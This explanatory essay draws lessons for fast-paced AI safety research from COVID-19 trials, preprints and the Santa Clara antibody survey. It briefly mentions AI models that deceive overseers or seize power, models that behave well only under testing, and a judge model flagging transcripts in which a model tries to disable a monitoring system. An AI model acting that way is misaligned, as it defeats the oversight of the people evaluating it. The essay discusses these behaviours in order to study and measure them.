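# What COVID-19 and wartime science can teach urgent AI safety research

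## Why do AI safety researchers compare their work to the pandemic and the war?

AI safety research is the study of how to build and use artificial intelligence without serious accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Alignment researchers try to make an AI model pursue the goals its developers intend. Interpretability researchers examine the computations inside a model to work out why it behaves as it does. Evaluators design structured tests, called AI evaluations, of what a model can do or tends to do. AI control researchers assume that a model may be untrustworthy and look for ways to use it safely anyway. Some researchers study harms that current systems already cause. Others work mainly on future systems more capable than people, and on the possibility that such systems would pursue their own aims, deceive the people in charge and eventually take power from them.

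Testing for that last possibility is hard, because a capable system might behave well in a test either because it is safe or because it is good at hiding that it isn't. Holden Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who kept winning while secretly using performance-enhancing drugs, even as his sport was cracking down on them.

Many of these researchers also feel they are working against a deadline. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, a January 2025 essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak explains why by comparing AI with aviation. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident per 16 million flights, but it took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre by a factor of roughly 100. AI safety, he writes, does not have 50 years. He adds that human institutions adapt more slowly than the technology changes, so existing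 systems alone cannot make AI safe by default.

People disagree about how long the field has. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. papetoast, a user of the discussion site LessWrong who keeps a table of dated statements about advanced AI, lists that goal under October 2025, next to an automated "research intern" due in September 2026. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached the intern stage, by its own measurements. A company's target is not a neutral forecast, but this one matters to safety researchers because a system that can do AI research could speed up the development of its successors. Anyone who takes the date seriously would conclude that less than a year and a half is left.

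At the slow end, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) that its median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. To qualify, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Part of the 22-year gap, though probably not all of it, comes from the difference between the two milestones, since a machine that can do AI research need not also be an excellent lawyer.

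The analogy with the pandemic and the war appeals most to people who expect advanced AI soon. Researchers who expect it in 2028 rather than 2050 can't plan for science at its ordinary pace, so they want to know what happened when other scientists had to provide answers for pressing decisions within weeks or months. The Second World War and COVID-19 are the obvious places to look.

### A dispute over sloppy work

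Lawrence Chan, who posts on LessWrong as LawrenceC, published *Quality Matters Most When Stakes are Highest* on 20 April 2026. Chan has done alignment research at Redwood Research and METR, which measures what AI models can do, and now works at Cal OES, California's emergency services office.

Chan begins with a scandal in biology. In 2004 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk reported in *Science* that he and his colleagues had made the first cloned human embryo and grown a line of stem cells from it. A year later he claimed eleven more cell lines, each matched to a patient with diabetes, a rare immune disorder or a spinal cord injury. Investigators concluded that the 2004 cells came from an unfertilised egg that had started dividing on its own. The eleven later lines did not exist, and the data for all of them came from two samples. Hwang had given hope to people including Chan's father,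 who walks on crutches.

Chan suspects that Hwang's 2004 paper may have started as a real mistake rather than deliberate fraud, and that by 2005, with a nation watching and patients writing letters, Hwang could no longer bring himself to admit that he had failed. Chan believes that the next decade will largely settle whether humanity gets through the century, and he worries that this belief puts similar pressure on his colleagues. He gives mundane examples of slipping standards. A researcher might accept code written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, without reading it carefully, leave a confusing result unexplained, or trust an interpretability tool because its output looks sensible. They might also keep quiet about a suspicious evaluation run because the model's release date is near, or drop the caveats from a paper so that more people will read it. Chan argues that misleading research only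 does harm, however little time there is, and that researchers should admit what they cannot yet do.

A commenter on Chan's post agreed with it about honesty, and suggested retitling it "Honesty matters most when stakes are highest", but disagreed about quality. The commenter expected computing power and human attention to be scarce during a period of extremely fast AI progress. Because extra effort on any one safeguard brings less and less, the best plan would often be to put moderate effort into several at once, such as training the model towards the right goals, auditing its internals and controlling what it can do. Each would get far less care than is ideal, but the commenter thought it would be a huge mistake to concentrate on only one. Time would also be scarce, which would make work that takes a long time to produce benefits less valuable. Conditions would therefore resemble the Second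 World War or the reaction to COVID-19 more than the careful preparation of an important cure. In return, the commenter wanted candour, and liked the precedent set by some AI companies, which already list the flaws of their own procedures in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

The commenter is more convincing on the Hwang case, since Hwang's offence in 2005 was deception, which slower work would not have cured. Chan's mundane examples are harder to explain as dishonesty. A researcher who never read the code cannot disclose a bug in it. Researchers can disclose only the flaws that somebody has found, and finding them takes the time and attention that the commenter expects to run short.

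Candour can also help a researcher's opponents, as another participant in the discussion showed with the history of the ozone layer. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina had proposed that industrial chemicals called CFCs destroy ozone. They then discovered a caveat that implied a much smaller effect, and published it even though the CFC industry could use it against them. By this account, publishing it earned them respect from people who had assumed their minds were made up, and later evidence moved the consensus back towards their theory. The participant admits that it is hard to know what would have happened if they had hidden the result.

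One commenter also put the disagreement about quality in mathematical terms, proposing that quality grows with the logarithm of effort, quality = log(effort), while impact grows exponentially with quality, impact = exp(k × quality), with k greater than 1. Together these give impact = effort^k. Doubling the effort then more than doubles the impact, so a research group should put all its effort into one project. With k = 2, ten units of effort on a single project yield an impact of 100, whereas one unit on each of ten projects yields 10 in total. With k below 1, spreading the effort yields more. The commenter argued for a high k because other people can build immediately on a thoroughly checked result, which may make it worth more than ten dubious papers. Nobody in the thread offered a measurement of k.

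Someone replied that this works only if the one project turns out to be important, whereas ten papers give ten chances to find an important question, and somebody can replicate the best of them in detail afterwards. Suppose that one question in ten matters, that nobody knows which, and that the group has 20 units of effort, with k still at 2. If it puts all its effort into one question at random, the expected impact is a tenth of 400, or 40. If it puts one unit into each question and the remaining ten into the question that looks most important, the impact is 11 squared, or 121, provided that the quick studies pointed to the right one. If they are so poor that they point at random, the expected impact drops to about 13, which is worse than choosing one question blindly. So even a strategy of many quick studies needs a minimum of quality in each.

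In another comment thread, one reader thought that excessive safety standards already stall progress in medicine. Someone replied that safety standards limit the harm an experiment may do to people, while research standards exist so that its conclusion is true. An emergency may justify a riskier experiment, but a badly designed experiment doesn't provide evidence even in an emergency.

Other readers blamed the pressure itself. One said urgency had made their own alignment work worse because they reasoned backwards from whatever result seemed reachable instead of trying to understand the problem. Another took Chan's worry as an argument for pausing AI research altogether, and someone replied that nobody has a plan for doing so globally.

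The commenter who cited the war and the pandemic described neither. The historical record can help answer whether scientists in those emergencies gained by working roughly, and on which kinds of question.

### The terms

A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before outside experts have reviewed it for a journal. A minister might quote one within days of its release. Peer review is the assessment of a paper by independent experts before a journal publishes it. A reviewer might notice, for example, that the authors counted some patients twice, and the editor would send the paper back. Reviewers usually read only the manuscript and seldom see the laboratory, so they can miss invented data, as they did with Hwang's 2004 paper.

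An observational study compares people who received different treatments without being randomly assigned to them. If doctors give a new drug mostly to younger patients, the patients who take it will survive more often even if it does nothing. In a randomised trial, the experimenters assign treatments by chance, so the groups differ only by luck and treatment. For example, if a computer randomly assigns each arriving patient to the drug or to usual care, both groups end up with similar proportions of young and old patients.

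Chance can still mislead researchers. A type I error is claiming an effect that does not exist, as when a useless drug seems to work because healthier patients happened to be assigned to it. A type II error is missing a real effect, as when a trial of thirty patients finds nothing and hospitals drop a drug that would have saved one patient in twenty. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 25% of patients to 20%, and researchers use the customary 5% threshold, under which one useless drug in twenty still appears to have an effect. A trial with 100 patients per group then has about a 13% chance of detecting the benefit. An 80% chance requires roughly 1,100 patients per group.

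Low power also makes positive findings less trustworthy. If ten of 100 candidate drugs work, the 90 that don't will produce four or five false positives, whatever the size of the trials. At 80% power, the trials also detect eight of the working drugs, so a little over a third of the positive findings are false. At 13% power, they detect only about one, and more than three quarters of the positive findings are false. A rush of small studies can therefore miss most of the drugs that work and still generate news about ones that don't.

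The same arithmetic applies to AI evaluations. If a model deceives its user in one run out of 200, an evaluator who looks at 100 independent runs has about a 60% chance of seeing no deception.

### Four measures

Emergencies are better compared on four measures than on speed alone: the time to a usable answer, the chance that the answer is wrong, the time to correct an error, and the harm done by acting on the answer in the meantime. A usable answer is one good enough to change what a doctor, a commander or a developer does next.

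The four fit together in a rough formula. Let a quick study arrive G months before a slow and reliable one, and let q be the chance that the quick answer is wrong. Acting on a right answer brings a benefit B each month. Acting on a wrong one does harm H each month, for the C months until somebody corrects it. On average, acting on the quick answer pays when

(1 − q) × B × G > q × H × C.

For example, a quick answer might have a 0.3 chance of being wrong (q) and arrive four months before the slow study's (G), with acting on it saving 100 lives a month if it is right and losing 100 a month if it is wrong. If the slow study goes ahead and corrects any error as soon as it arrives, the error lasts four months (C), and acting early saves 280 lives on average and loses 120. If a quick study of the same quality persuades everyone that the slow one is unnecessary, and a wrong belief lasts for 24 months,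 the average loss is 720 lives and waiting would have been better.

These terms help explain much of the LessWrong discussion. The commenter who expects wartime conditions is thinking mainly of G, the value of having something early, while Chan is worried about q. Several other readers proposed ways to shorten C. One of them, who is replicating AI safety studies, suggested that organisations pay a bounty of perhaps $25,000 to anyone who finds a bug that qualitatively changes a result, with a third party as judge. Another participant doubted that replication would catch the deeper faults, because replicators are generally junior, hesitate to criticise established work and lack the context for the most incisive objections. The replicator agreed that this was a core limitation. Someone else pointed out that nobody reads the Python interpreter line by line before using it, and that checks on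 AI-written code have to work at scale too, perhaps through handwritten tests.

The harm from acting in the meantime is the hardest of the four to estimate for AI. In medicine it can at least be counted. According to one reader, Anil Potti's work on cancer diagnostics at Duke University reached the clinic before other researchers found out how much data was missing. Doctors can withdraw a bad test or drug. Another reader thought this was the main difference from AI, where the worst error would leave nobody to correct it.

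## How useful was the mass of studies produced in the first months of COVID-19?

Journals published 93% of the studies on the SARS epidemic of the early 2000s after it had ended, according to an estimate in *Changes in health communication in the age of COVID-19*. When a related virus appeared in January 2020, many scientists avoided that delay by posting preprints. Submissions to medRxiv, a preprint server for medicine, rose tenfold within a few months, according to Joseph Bak-Coleman and Carl Bergstrom's Scientific American article *A High-Speed Scientific Hive Mind Emerged from the COVID Pandemic*.

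Fraser, Brierley and colleagues (2021), in *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*, counted more than 19,000 COVID-19 papers by the end of April 2020, about 35% of them preprints. By the end of October the total had passed 125,000, about a quarter of them preprints. medRxiv held 7,882 preprints, more than any other server. The Zika epidemic of 2015 and 2016 produced 78 preprints on bioRxiv, medRxiv's older sister site for biology.

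Journals also processed COVID-19 papers faster than usual. Early in the pandemic, the median COVID-19 paper took six days from submission to acceptance, according to *Day-to-day discovery of preprint–publication links*, whereas biomedical papers usually take more than five months from submission to publication. These intervals aren't directly comparable, because the second also includes the time from acceptance to publication. Fraser and colleagues found a smaller difference in a closer comparison of preprints that journals went on to publish in 2020. The median time from posting to publication was 68 days for COVID-19 preprints and 116 days for the rest.

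Some of this speed was clearly useful. The World Health Organization published instructions for a diagnostic test two weeks after the first English-language note about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. It could do so because Chinese scientists had already released the virus's genome. Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom also credit rapid sharing among doctors with the discovery that severely ill patients were prone to dangerous blood clots, which led hospitals to give them anticoagulants. Both results were easy to recognize, because a genome sequence either matches the virus or it doesn't, and an unusual number of clots stands out on a ward. It is much harder to see whether a drug saves one patient in twenty, which was the kind of question most clinical trials had to answer.

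### Were preprints the problem?

Unreviewed papers are an obvious concern, and several groups have checked them. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 preprints with their journal versions published by the end of April 2020. A main conclusion changed distinctly in 17.2% of the COVID-19 abstracts and in 7.2% of the others. Most of these changes were matters of degree, and only one of the 184 published abstracts contradicted its preprint.

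Preprints of randomised trials held up even better. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* covers 152 posted in 2021, of which 119 later appeared in a journal. The two versions differed in their outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions in 65 of those 119, but the main conclusion changed in only two.

Such comparisons favour preprints because they leave out those that no journal accepted. When Brierley and colleagues took their sample, journals had published only 4% of COVID-19 preprints, perhaps the strongest ones. Agreement between the two versions also shows only that review did not change the conclusion, which may still rest on too few patients, since review cannot add patients to a finished trial. Among 251 reports of randomised COVID-19 trials in *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, the median size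 was 100 patients in preprints and 103 in journals.

Retraction rates support the same conclusion. *Journal Retraction Rates and Citation Metrics* found that 38 of the 74,993 COVID-19 papers in the database PubMed Central had been withdrawn by November 2020, or about 5 in 10,000. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Furuse, 2024) found 6 retractions per 10,000 among all medical papers from 1999 to 2022. The COVID-19 figure will rise because investigations take years, but Furuse also compared papers from the same years and found a lower rate for COVID-19 than for tuberculosis, hepatitis C or influenza. *Characteristics of Retracted Research Articles About COVID-19 vs Other Topics* counted 138 withdrawn COVID-19 studies up to May 2022. Of these, 37 (27%) were preprints, which is close to the preprint share of the literature in 2020. Two of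 the most notorious withdrawn papers had passed peer review at *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

Preprints did differ from other papers in how many people saw them. Fraser and colleagues found that news outlets covered 28.7% of COVID-19 preprints on bioRxiv and medRxiv, against 1% of preprints on other subjects. One preprint from 31 January 2020 claimed an "uncanny similarity" between parts of the new virus and HIV. Critics publicly rebutted it, and its authors withdrew it within three days. It still became the fourth most tweeted COVID-19 preprint of the period, with more than 16,000 tweets, some presumably from its critics. The fast correction shortened the time the error went unanswered, but people had already read the claim.

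A low retraction rate is weak evidence that the studies were useful. Editors retract papers for fraud or serious error, but a trial can be honest and accurately reported and still be too small to show whether a treatment works.

### Hundreds of small trials

Janiaud, Axfors and colleagues (2020), in *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, searched registries, preprint servers and journals for every trial of a COVID-19 treatment or preventive measure in the first 100 days, up to 9 April 2020. They found 689, with a median planned size of 120 people (683 and 118 in a revision of the paper). Registrations rose from one every two days in January to 17 a day in April. About three quarters of the trials were randomised, and 110 tested only hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug. None studied social distancing, which governments had by then imposed on billions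 of people.

Results came slowly. By 6 July 2020, investigators had completed only 35 of the trials. Among the 112 with detailed recruitment figures, the median trial had enrolled about 15% of its target. In *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials*, Mainoli, Machado and colleagues (2021) followed 580 treatment trials and found that 33 of the 251 due to finish by mid-September 2020 had done so.

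A shortage of patients was part of the reason. Some hospitals ran out of cases when the local wave passed, and elsewhere trials competed for the same people. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 should force soul searching over fragmented US clinical trials system* reports that Janet Woodcock, a senior official at the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), called the situation "like starvation in the midst of plenty", because major medical centres had too many trials while patients in the rest of the country had none to join. She also said the FDA expected only about 6% of trial arms (groups of patients who all receive the same treatment) to produce data that anyone could act on. An article on Global Cause, which appears to describe the same FDA assessment, attributes the failure to low rates of randomisation, too little statistical power and heavy duplication. Since Janiaud and colleagues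 found that most early trials did randomise, having too few patients was probably a more common fault than not randomising, at least at the start.

Trials were badly distributed across treatments as well as spread thinly. *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* (Maguire, McLean and colleagues, 2020) covered 728 registered studies, which were testing 109 drugs and cell therapies. Of those treatments, 62 appeared in only one study arm. Three quarters of the studies involved a single site. Meanwhile, 169 smaller trials were testing the same treatments as the 11 largest trials that Janiaud and colleagues found, each of which aimed to recruit more than 5,000 people. The person on LessWrong who defended ten quick papers over one careful one assumed that somebody would pick out the most promising result and replicate it in detail. But in early 2020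 the quick studies and the follow-up were running at the same time and recruiting from the same wards.

Small trials have proper uses. A phase 2 trial, which looks for early signs of benefit and a suitable dose, may need only a hundred patients. Designs also improved quickly, with the share of newly registered trials planning for more than 500 people rising from 5.1% in February to 18.6% in March. But many small trials were not meant as preliminary work. *Exploring trial publication and research waste in COVID-19 randomised trials* (Fincham, Hohlfeld and colleagues, 2024) examined 357 randomised trials of hydroxychloroquine, corticosteroids or vitamin D from the first two years. More than half of those that stated a phase were labelled phase 3, the stage meant to settle whether a treatment works, yet 44% of those that gave a target planned to enrol 100 patients or fewer.

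### What 120 patients can show

The median trial had 60 patients on a drug and 60 on usual care. If we again assume that the drug cuts deaths from 25% to 20%, on average 12 patients die on the drug and 15 on usual care. Chance alone typically shifts that three-death gap by four or five deaths in either direction. The trial needs a gap of about nine to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

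The chance of getting one can be worked out from the standard error, which measures how far luck typically pushes an estimate from the truth. For the difference between two death rates p₁ and p₂, with n patients per group, it is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n] = √[(0.1875 + 0.16) / 60] ≈ 0.076,

or 7.6 percentage points. The real benefit, 5 points, is only 0.66 standard errors. A significant result requires 1.96, so luck has to supply the other 1.3, which happens about one time in ten.

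| Patients per group | Expected gap in deaths | Gap needed for significance | Chance of detecting the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | about 9 | 10% |
| 200 | 10 | about 16 | 22% |
| 500 | 25 | about 26 | 47% |
| 1,100 | 55 | about 38 | 80% |

The one trial in ten that succeeds will exaggerate the drug's benefit. If success requires nine fewer deaths and the drug prevents three, the reported benefit will be about three times the true one. Doctors who read the trial will expect too much of the drug, and a later, larger trial will look disappointing even though the drug works.

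Some trials tested for larger effects, which are easier to detect. Even so, of the trials in Mainoli and colleagues' sample with death as the main outcome, only three were large enough to detect a halving of mortality if 2% of untreated patients died. If 10% died, 38 were large enough.

### Why small trials seldom add up to a large one

In principle, the shortfall is easy to fix afterwards by combining the trials. If 18 hospitals each ran the 120-patient trial above, about two would report a significant benefit and 16 would not, so anyone who just counted the significant results would decide that the drug had failed. A meta-analysis avoids this mistake by averaging the measured effects, with more weight on the more precise trials. It still compares patients only with others in the same trial, since death rates vary between hospitals for many reasons besides the drug. The standard error of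 the average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, from 7.6 points to 7.6/√18, or about 1.8. The chance of detecting the 5-point benefit rises to 80%, as high as it would be in a single trial of 2,160 patients.

Averaging results across trials works only if the trials measured the same outcome. Oxygen levels from one trial can't be averaged with deaths from another. Over half of the trials in Janiaud and colleagues' revised count did not list death as an outcome. In Mainoli and colleagues' sample, the most common main outcomes were measures of breathing. Death, a standard scale of clinical status and length of hospital stay were each the main outcome in only 5% to 13% of trials. Maguire and colleagues found 62 treatments that each appeared in only one study arm, so there were no other results to average with theirs.

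Missing results do more damage because they can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose 110 groups each run the 120-patient trial on a drug that does nothing, and 25% of patients die either way. By luck, roughly half the trials will show fewer deaths on the drug. If only those investigators publish, their results will show an average death rate about 6 percentage points lower on the drug, a larger benefit than the effective drug in the earlier example provides. Pooling makes matters worse because an average of 55 trials looks very precise.

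Real publication is not that selective, but many tr

ial results do go unpublished. Fincham and colleagues found no public results for 250 of their 357 trials by October 2022. The odds of publication were nearly three times as high for trials that aimed to enrol more than 300 patients as for those that aimed for 100 or fewer. The researchers did not test whether favourable results were more likely to be published, so the size of any distortion is unknown.

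Averaging trials also doesn't remove a bias they share. If investigators in every trial give the drug to slightly healthier patients, the average has the same error, with a narrower confidence interval. Unreliable studies can also distort the average. Furuse notes that a meta-analysis at first supported the antiparasitic drug ivermectin as a COVID-19 treatment, but the effect lost statistical significance once researchers removed retracted and questionable studies. Nor does a large number of patients make up for the lack of a control group. Mello and Magnus, in *The Uncertain Impact of Accelerating Science*, describe how US doctors gave blood plasma from recovered patients to nearly 70,000 people under a federal programme without one. That was enough people for about thirty randomised trials of 2,200 each, but the programme could not show conclusively whether plasma helped.

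Pooling is most useful when investigators agree beforehand on which patients to enrol, what to compare and which outcome to count, and commit to releasing the results whatever they are. They can then start combining data while the trials are still running. Without such an agreement, reviewers have to wait for whatever results are published. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concluded in February 2021 that hydroxychloroquine had little or no effect on the risk of death and that researchers should stop running trials of it as a treatment. Janiaud and colleagues had found 110 trials of the drug ten months earlier, and Fincham and colleagues identified eight more that were registered after the Cochrane review came out.

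## How did a small test error undermine the Santa Clara infection estimate?

Most early drug trials had too few patients. In April 2020, Stanford researchers tested 3,330 people for antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. Even with that many people, the survey could not support its main claim, because the researchers knew too little about how often their test gave a positive result for someone who had never had the virus.

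At the time, nobody knew how many people had caught COVID-19. Clinics mostly tested people who were already ill, and a swab detects the virus only while someone is shedding it. Antibodies, which the immune system makes in response to infection, stay in the blood longer, so a blood test can find people who had the virus weeks ago and never saw a doctor.

The infection estimate mattered politically because it affects the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die. A county with 100 deaths has a rate of 1% if 10,000 people were infected, but 0.2% if 50,000 were. Governments had justified stay-at-home orders partly with projections that more than 2 million Americans would die without strict measures. If 200 million Americans eventually caught the virus, about 2 million would die at a fatality rate of 1%, and 300,000 at 0.15%. Both numbers are terrible, but someone who believed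 the second might well doubt that closing schools and businesses was justified.

### From 50 positive tests to 81,000 infections

*COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues, 2020), a preprint posted on 17 April, reports a study of volunteers recruited through Facebook advertisements. On 3 and 4 April, the researchers took small blood samples from the volunteers in their cars at two county parks and a church. Fifty of the 3,330 tests, or 1.5%, were positive.

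Women made up 63% of the volunteers but 50% of the county's residents, and Hispanic people made up 8% of the volunteers but 26% of residents. To try to correct for such differences, the researchers weighted each volunteer by the county's share of people with the same zip code, sex and ethnicity, divided by the sample's share. If a group makes up 2% of the county and 1% of the sample, each volunteer from that group counts twice. Because the positive tests came disproportionately from underrepresented groups, weighting raised the estimate from 1.5% to 2.8%.

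The researchers then corrected for test errors under three sets of assumptions about the kit, which gave estimated infection rates from 2.5% to 4.2%. That meant 48,000 to 81,000 infections in a county with 956 confirmed cases, or 50 to 85 times as many. They projected about 100 deaths by 22 April and calculated a fatality rate of 0.12% to 0.2%. Earlier estimates from places with outbreaks had been between 0.5% and 1%.

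The researchers were soon writing op-eds and explaining their findings on national television, according to *Assessing Evidence vs. Truth in the Coronavirus Pandemic*, a column in *Chance* by the statistician Andrew Gelman. Meanwhile, statisticians checked the calculations on social media and within about a week found that the uncertainty ranges were wrong.

### How the correction works

A test's sensitivity is the share of true cases it detects, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly clears. Prevalence is the true share of a population with the condition, which in this survey was having antibodies to the virus. A kit with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity detects 80 of every 100 people who have antibodies and wrongly flags 5 of every 1,000 who don't.

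Positive results therefore come from two groups:

positive share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (positive share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator and was published in 1978. With the unweighted Santa Clara result and the kit above, it gives (0.015 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.995 − 1), or about 1.3%. Counting people gives the same result. A kit that wrongly flags 0.5% of 3,330 people produces about 17 false positives, which leaves 33 true positives. Since the kit detects only 80% of cases, about 42 people would have antibodies, or 1.3% of the sample.

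If the specificity is 98.5% instead, the kit produces 50 false positives among 3,330 people who have never had the virus. The survey found 50 positives, so the estimate drops to zero.

| Specificity | False positives expected among 3,330 uninfected people | Estimated prevalence at 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.9% |
| 99.5% | 17 | 1.3% |
| 99.0% | 33 | 0.6% |
| 98.5% | 50 | 0% |
| 98.1% | 63 | below zero, which is impossible |

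Errors in sensitivity matter much less than errors in specificity, because sensitivity affects only the few people who have antibodies, while specificity affects the thousands who don't. The team's two sources put sensitivity at 68% and 92%, yet at 99.5% specificity the unweighted estimate is 1.5% with the first figure and 1.1% with the second.

The evidence on the kit's specificity was limited. The manufacturer had tried it on 371 blood samples from before the pandemic and got two false positives, and the Stanford team tried it on 30 more and got none. Two errors in 401 samples is a specificity of 99.5%. A kit with a true specificity of 98.5% would make about six errors on 401 samples, but it would still make two or fewer about 6% of the time. So the infection estimate from a survey of 3,330 people depended on whether the low error count in a small validation test was partly luck.

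Bendavid and colleagues noticed part of the problem and warned in their discussion that a specificity below 97.9% would push the weighted estimate under 1%, with an uncertainty range that included zero. They left this out of the abstract, which gave the multiple of 50 to 85. The top of that range came from the scenario that used only the Stanford samples, which assumed that the kit missed a third of cases and never produced a false positive. Thirty correct results can't rule out false positives, since the team calculated that they were compatible with a specificity as low as 90.5%.

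### What the reanalyses found

Bennett and Steyvers (2020) reanalysed the figures within days in *Estimating COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*. They treated the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity as three unknowns and worked out which combinations fitted both the survey and the validation samples. This Bayesian approach doesn't fix the specificity at one value, so the estimated infection rate includes the uncertainty about it. The rate came out between 0.27% and 1.72%, or between 0.49% and 3.21% after they multiplied it by the factor that the original weighting had produced. Their headline range of 0.27% to 3.21% covers both cases and implies between 5 and 65 infections for every confirmed case.

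The lower limit depends partly on the analyst's starting assumptions. When Bennett and Steyvers started by assuming that every prevalence from 0% to 100% was equally likely, the weighted range began at 0.01%.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, made that equal-likelihood assumption and got a range of 0% to 1.8% without demographic weighting. They concluded that the original team had incorrectly applied its method for combining the uncertainties. They also questioned the weighting because it ignored age and spread 50 positive tests over 58 zip codes. A few positive tests in a zip code with few volunteers could move the estimate for the whole county.

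Neither reanalysis could correct for how the study recruited its volunteers. People who had been ill in March had a good reason to want an antibody test, which was hard to get elsewhere. Suppose 0.5% of residents had antibodies and those people were three times as likely to volunteer as everyone else. About 1.5% of the volunteers would then have antibodies, so even with a perfect test, the estimate would be about three times the true prevalence. Weighting by zip code and sex wouldn't remove the error, because people with antibodies could be overrepresented within every group.

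Johns Hopkins' *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, a short expert review of the preprint, raised the same concern and noted that similar kits had specificities from 93% to 100%. It concluded that the data didn't support the claim of dramatic under-reporting, although some under-reporting was expected. Chance also lists two BuzzFeed News reports about the study's conduct. One said that the founder of the airline JetBlue had helped fund it, and the other that a Stanford professor's wife had recruited people by claiming the test would show whether they could "return to work without fear". The preprint had thanked individual donors without naming them.

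### The authors' defence

The Stanford team posted a revision on 27 April, ten days after the original. It now used 13 sets of samples, totalling 3,324 specimens, to check specificity, and the combined estimate was still 99.5% (range 99.2% to 99.7%). If that range was right, false positives could not account for all 50 positive results. The unweighted prevalence was 1.2% (0.7% to 1.8%). The weighted estimate was still 2.8%, but its range had widened to between 1.3% and 4.7%.

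The team also argued that about 1,000 confirmed cases made a prevalence of zero absurd, and that volunteers who reported symptoms tested positive more often, which wouldn't happen if the positives were random errors. It said that during recruitment somebody had shared the survey link and inaccurate information about its purpose without permission. It also thought the volunteers looked unusually wealthy and healthy, which would push the estimate down. To check the effect of recruitment, it calculated that with a third as many volunteers reporting both cough and fever, the survey would have lost only two to four positives.

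The reply that the prevalence could not have been zero is correct, but it doesn't support the original estimate. Confirmed cases amounted to about 0.05% of the county's 1.9 million people, which rules out a prevalence of zero but not one of 0.3%. Gelman and Carpenter wrote that nobody thought the true rate was zero. They objected that the survey could not distinguish a low rate from the one the team had announced.

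The larger set of specificity samples was an improvement, but the team pooled the samples as if the kit made errors at the same rate in every laboratory. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, showed that the 13 sets differed from one another by more than chance would explain. Gelman and Carpenter therefore let the error rates vary between sites and estimated that prevalence was between 0.1% and 2.1%. To get this result, they had to assume that sensitivity did not vary wildly. Without that assumption, the upper limit rose to 16%, because only three sets of samples measured sensitivity.

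The check on recruitment is also limited. It relied on a fixed link between symptoms and positive tests, and did not cover people who volunteered because a relative had been ill or they had been travelling.

Deaths provide a rough independent check on the survey. By 22 April, 94 people had died of COVID-19 in the county. At the older fatality estimates of 0.5% to 1%, that implies 9,400 to 18,800 infections, or 0.5% to 1% of residents. Those numbers are well within Gelman and Carpenter's range, so the survey was compatible with the older fatality estimates it had seemed to refute.

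*Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* cites an estimated infection rate of 0.9% for California between 31 March and 7 April. If Santa Clara County had the same rate, it had about 17,500 infections, or 18 for each confirmed case, and a fatality rate slightly above 0.5%. The county's rate may have differed, since it had some of the state's first known cases. New York's first survey, announced on 23 April, found antibodies in 13.9% of the state's population, or about ten infections per confirmed case. The Stanford team was right that official counts had missed most infections, but there were probably far fewer than the 50 to 85 infections per confirmed case that it had estimated.

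Later survey teams also recruited differently. For *Estimated seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 antibodies among adults in Orange County, California* (2021), Bruckner, Parker and colleagues sent people a questionnaire that did not at first mention an antibody test, so that suspecting a past infection could not affect whether they replied.

The peer-reviewed version of the Santa Clara study, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), appeared 13 months after the preprint. It added age to the weighting and kept the estimate of 2.8%, now with a range of 1.3% to 4.2%. It estimated 53,000 infections, about 44 times the 1,200 cases then known, or 23,000 without weighting, about 19 times. The abstract gives neither multiple and is much more cautious than the preprint, concluding only that COVID-19 was "likely more widespread" than the case count indicated.

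Gelman wrote in his column that the Stanford team might have been right to believe the fatality rate was very low, but that its data didn't show it. He thought the team could have said openly that the survey was also consistent with near-zero prevalence, and that it believed the higher figure for other reasons. He did not consider the statistical mistakes unethical, since researchers make them all the time, but he thought researchers were obliged to acknowledge them quickly and make them easy for other people to find.

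### Rare behaviour and AI judges

AI evaluators have the same problem when they look for rare behaviour. They often can't read every transcript, so they use a second model, called a judge, to flag suspicious ones. Suppose a judge reads 10,000 transcripts and flags 60 of them (0.6%) as showing a model trying to switch off a monitoring system. If the judge catches 80% of real attempts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other transcripts, about 50 of the 60 flags are false.

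The correction gives (0.006 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.13%, which is about 13 transcripts. A developer who reported the raw 0.6% would overstate the rate nearly fivefold. Even 0.13% is uncertain, because if the judge's false-positive rate is 0.6% rather than 0.5%, the estimate falls to zero. To measure a false-positive rate of 0.5% to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 19,000 innocent transcripts, almost twice as many as the judge read.

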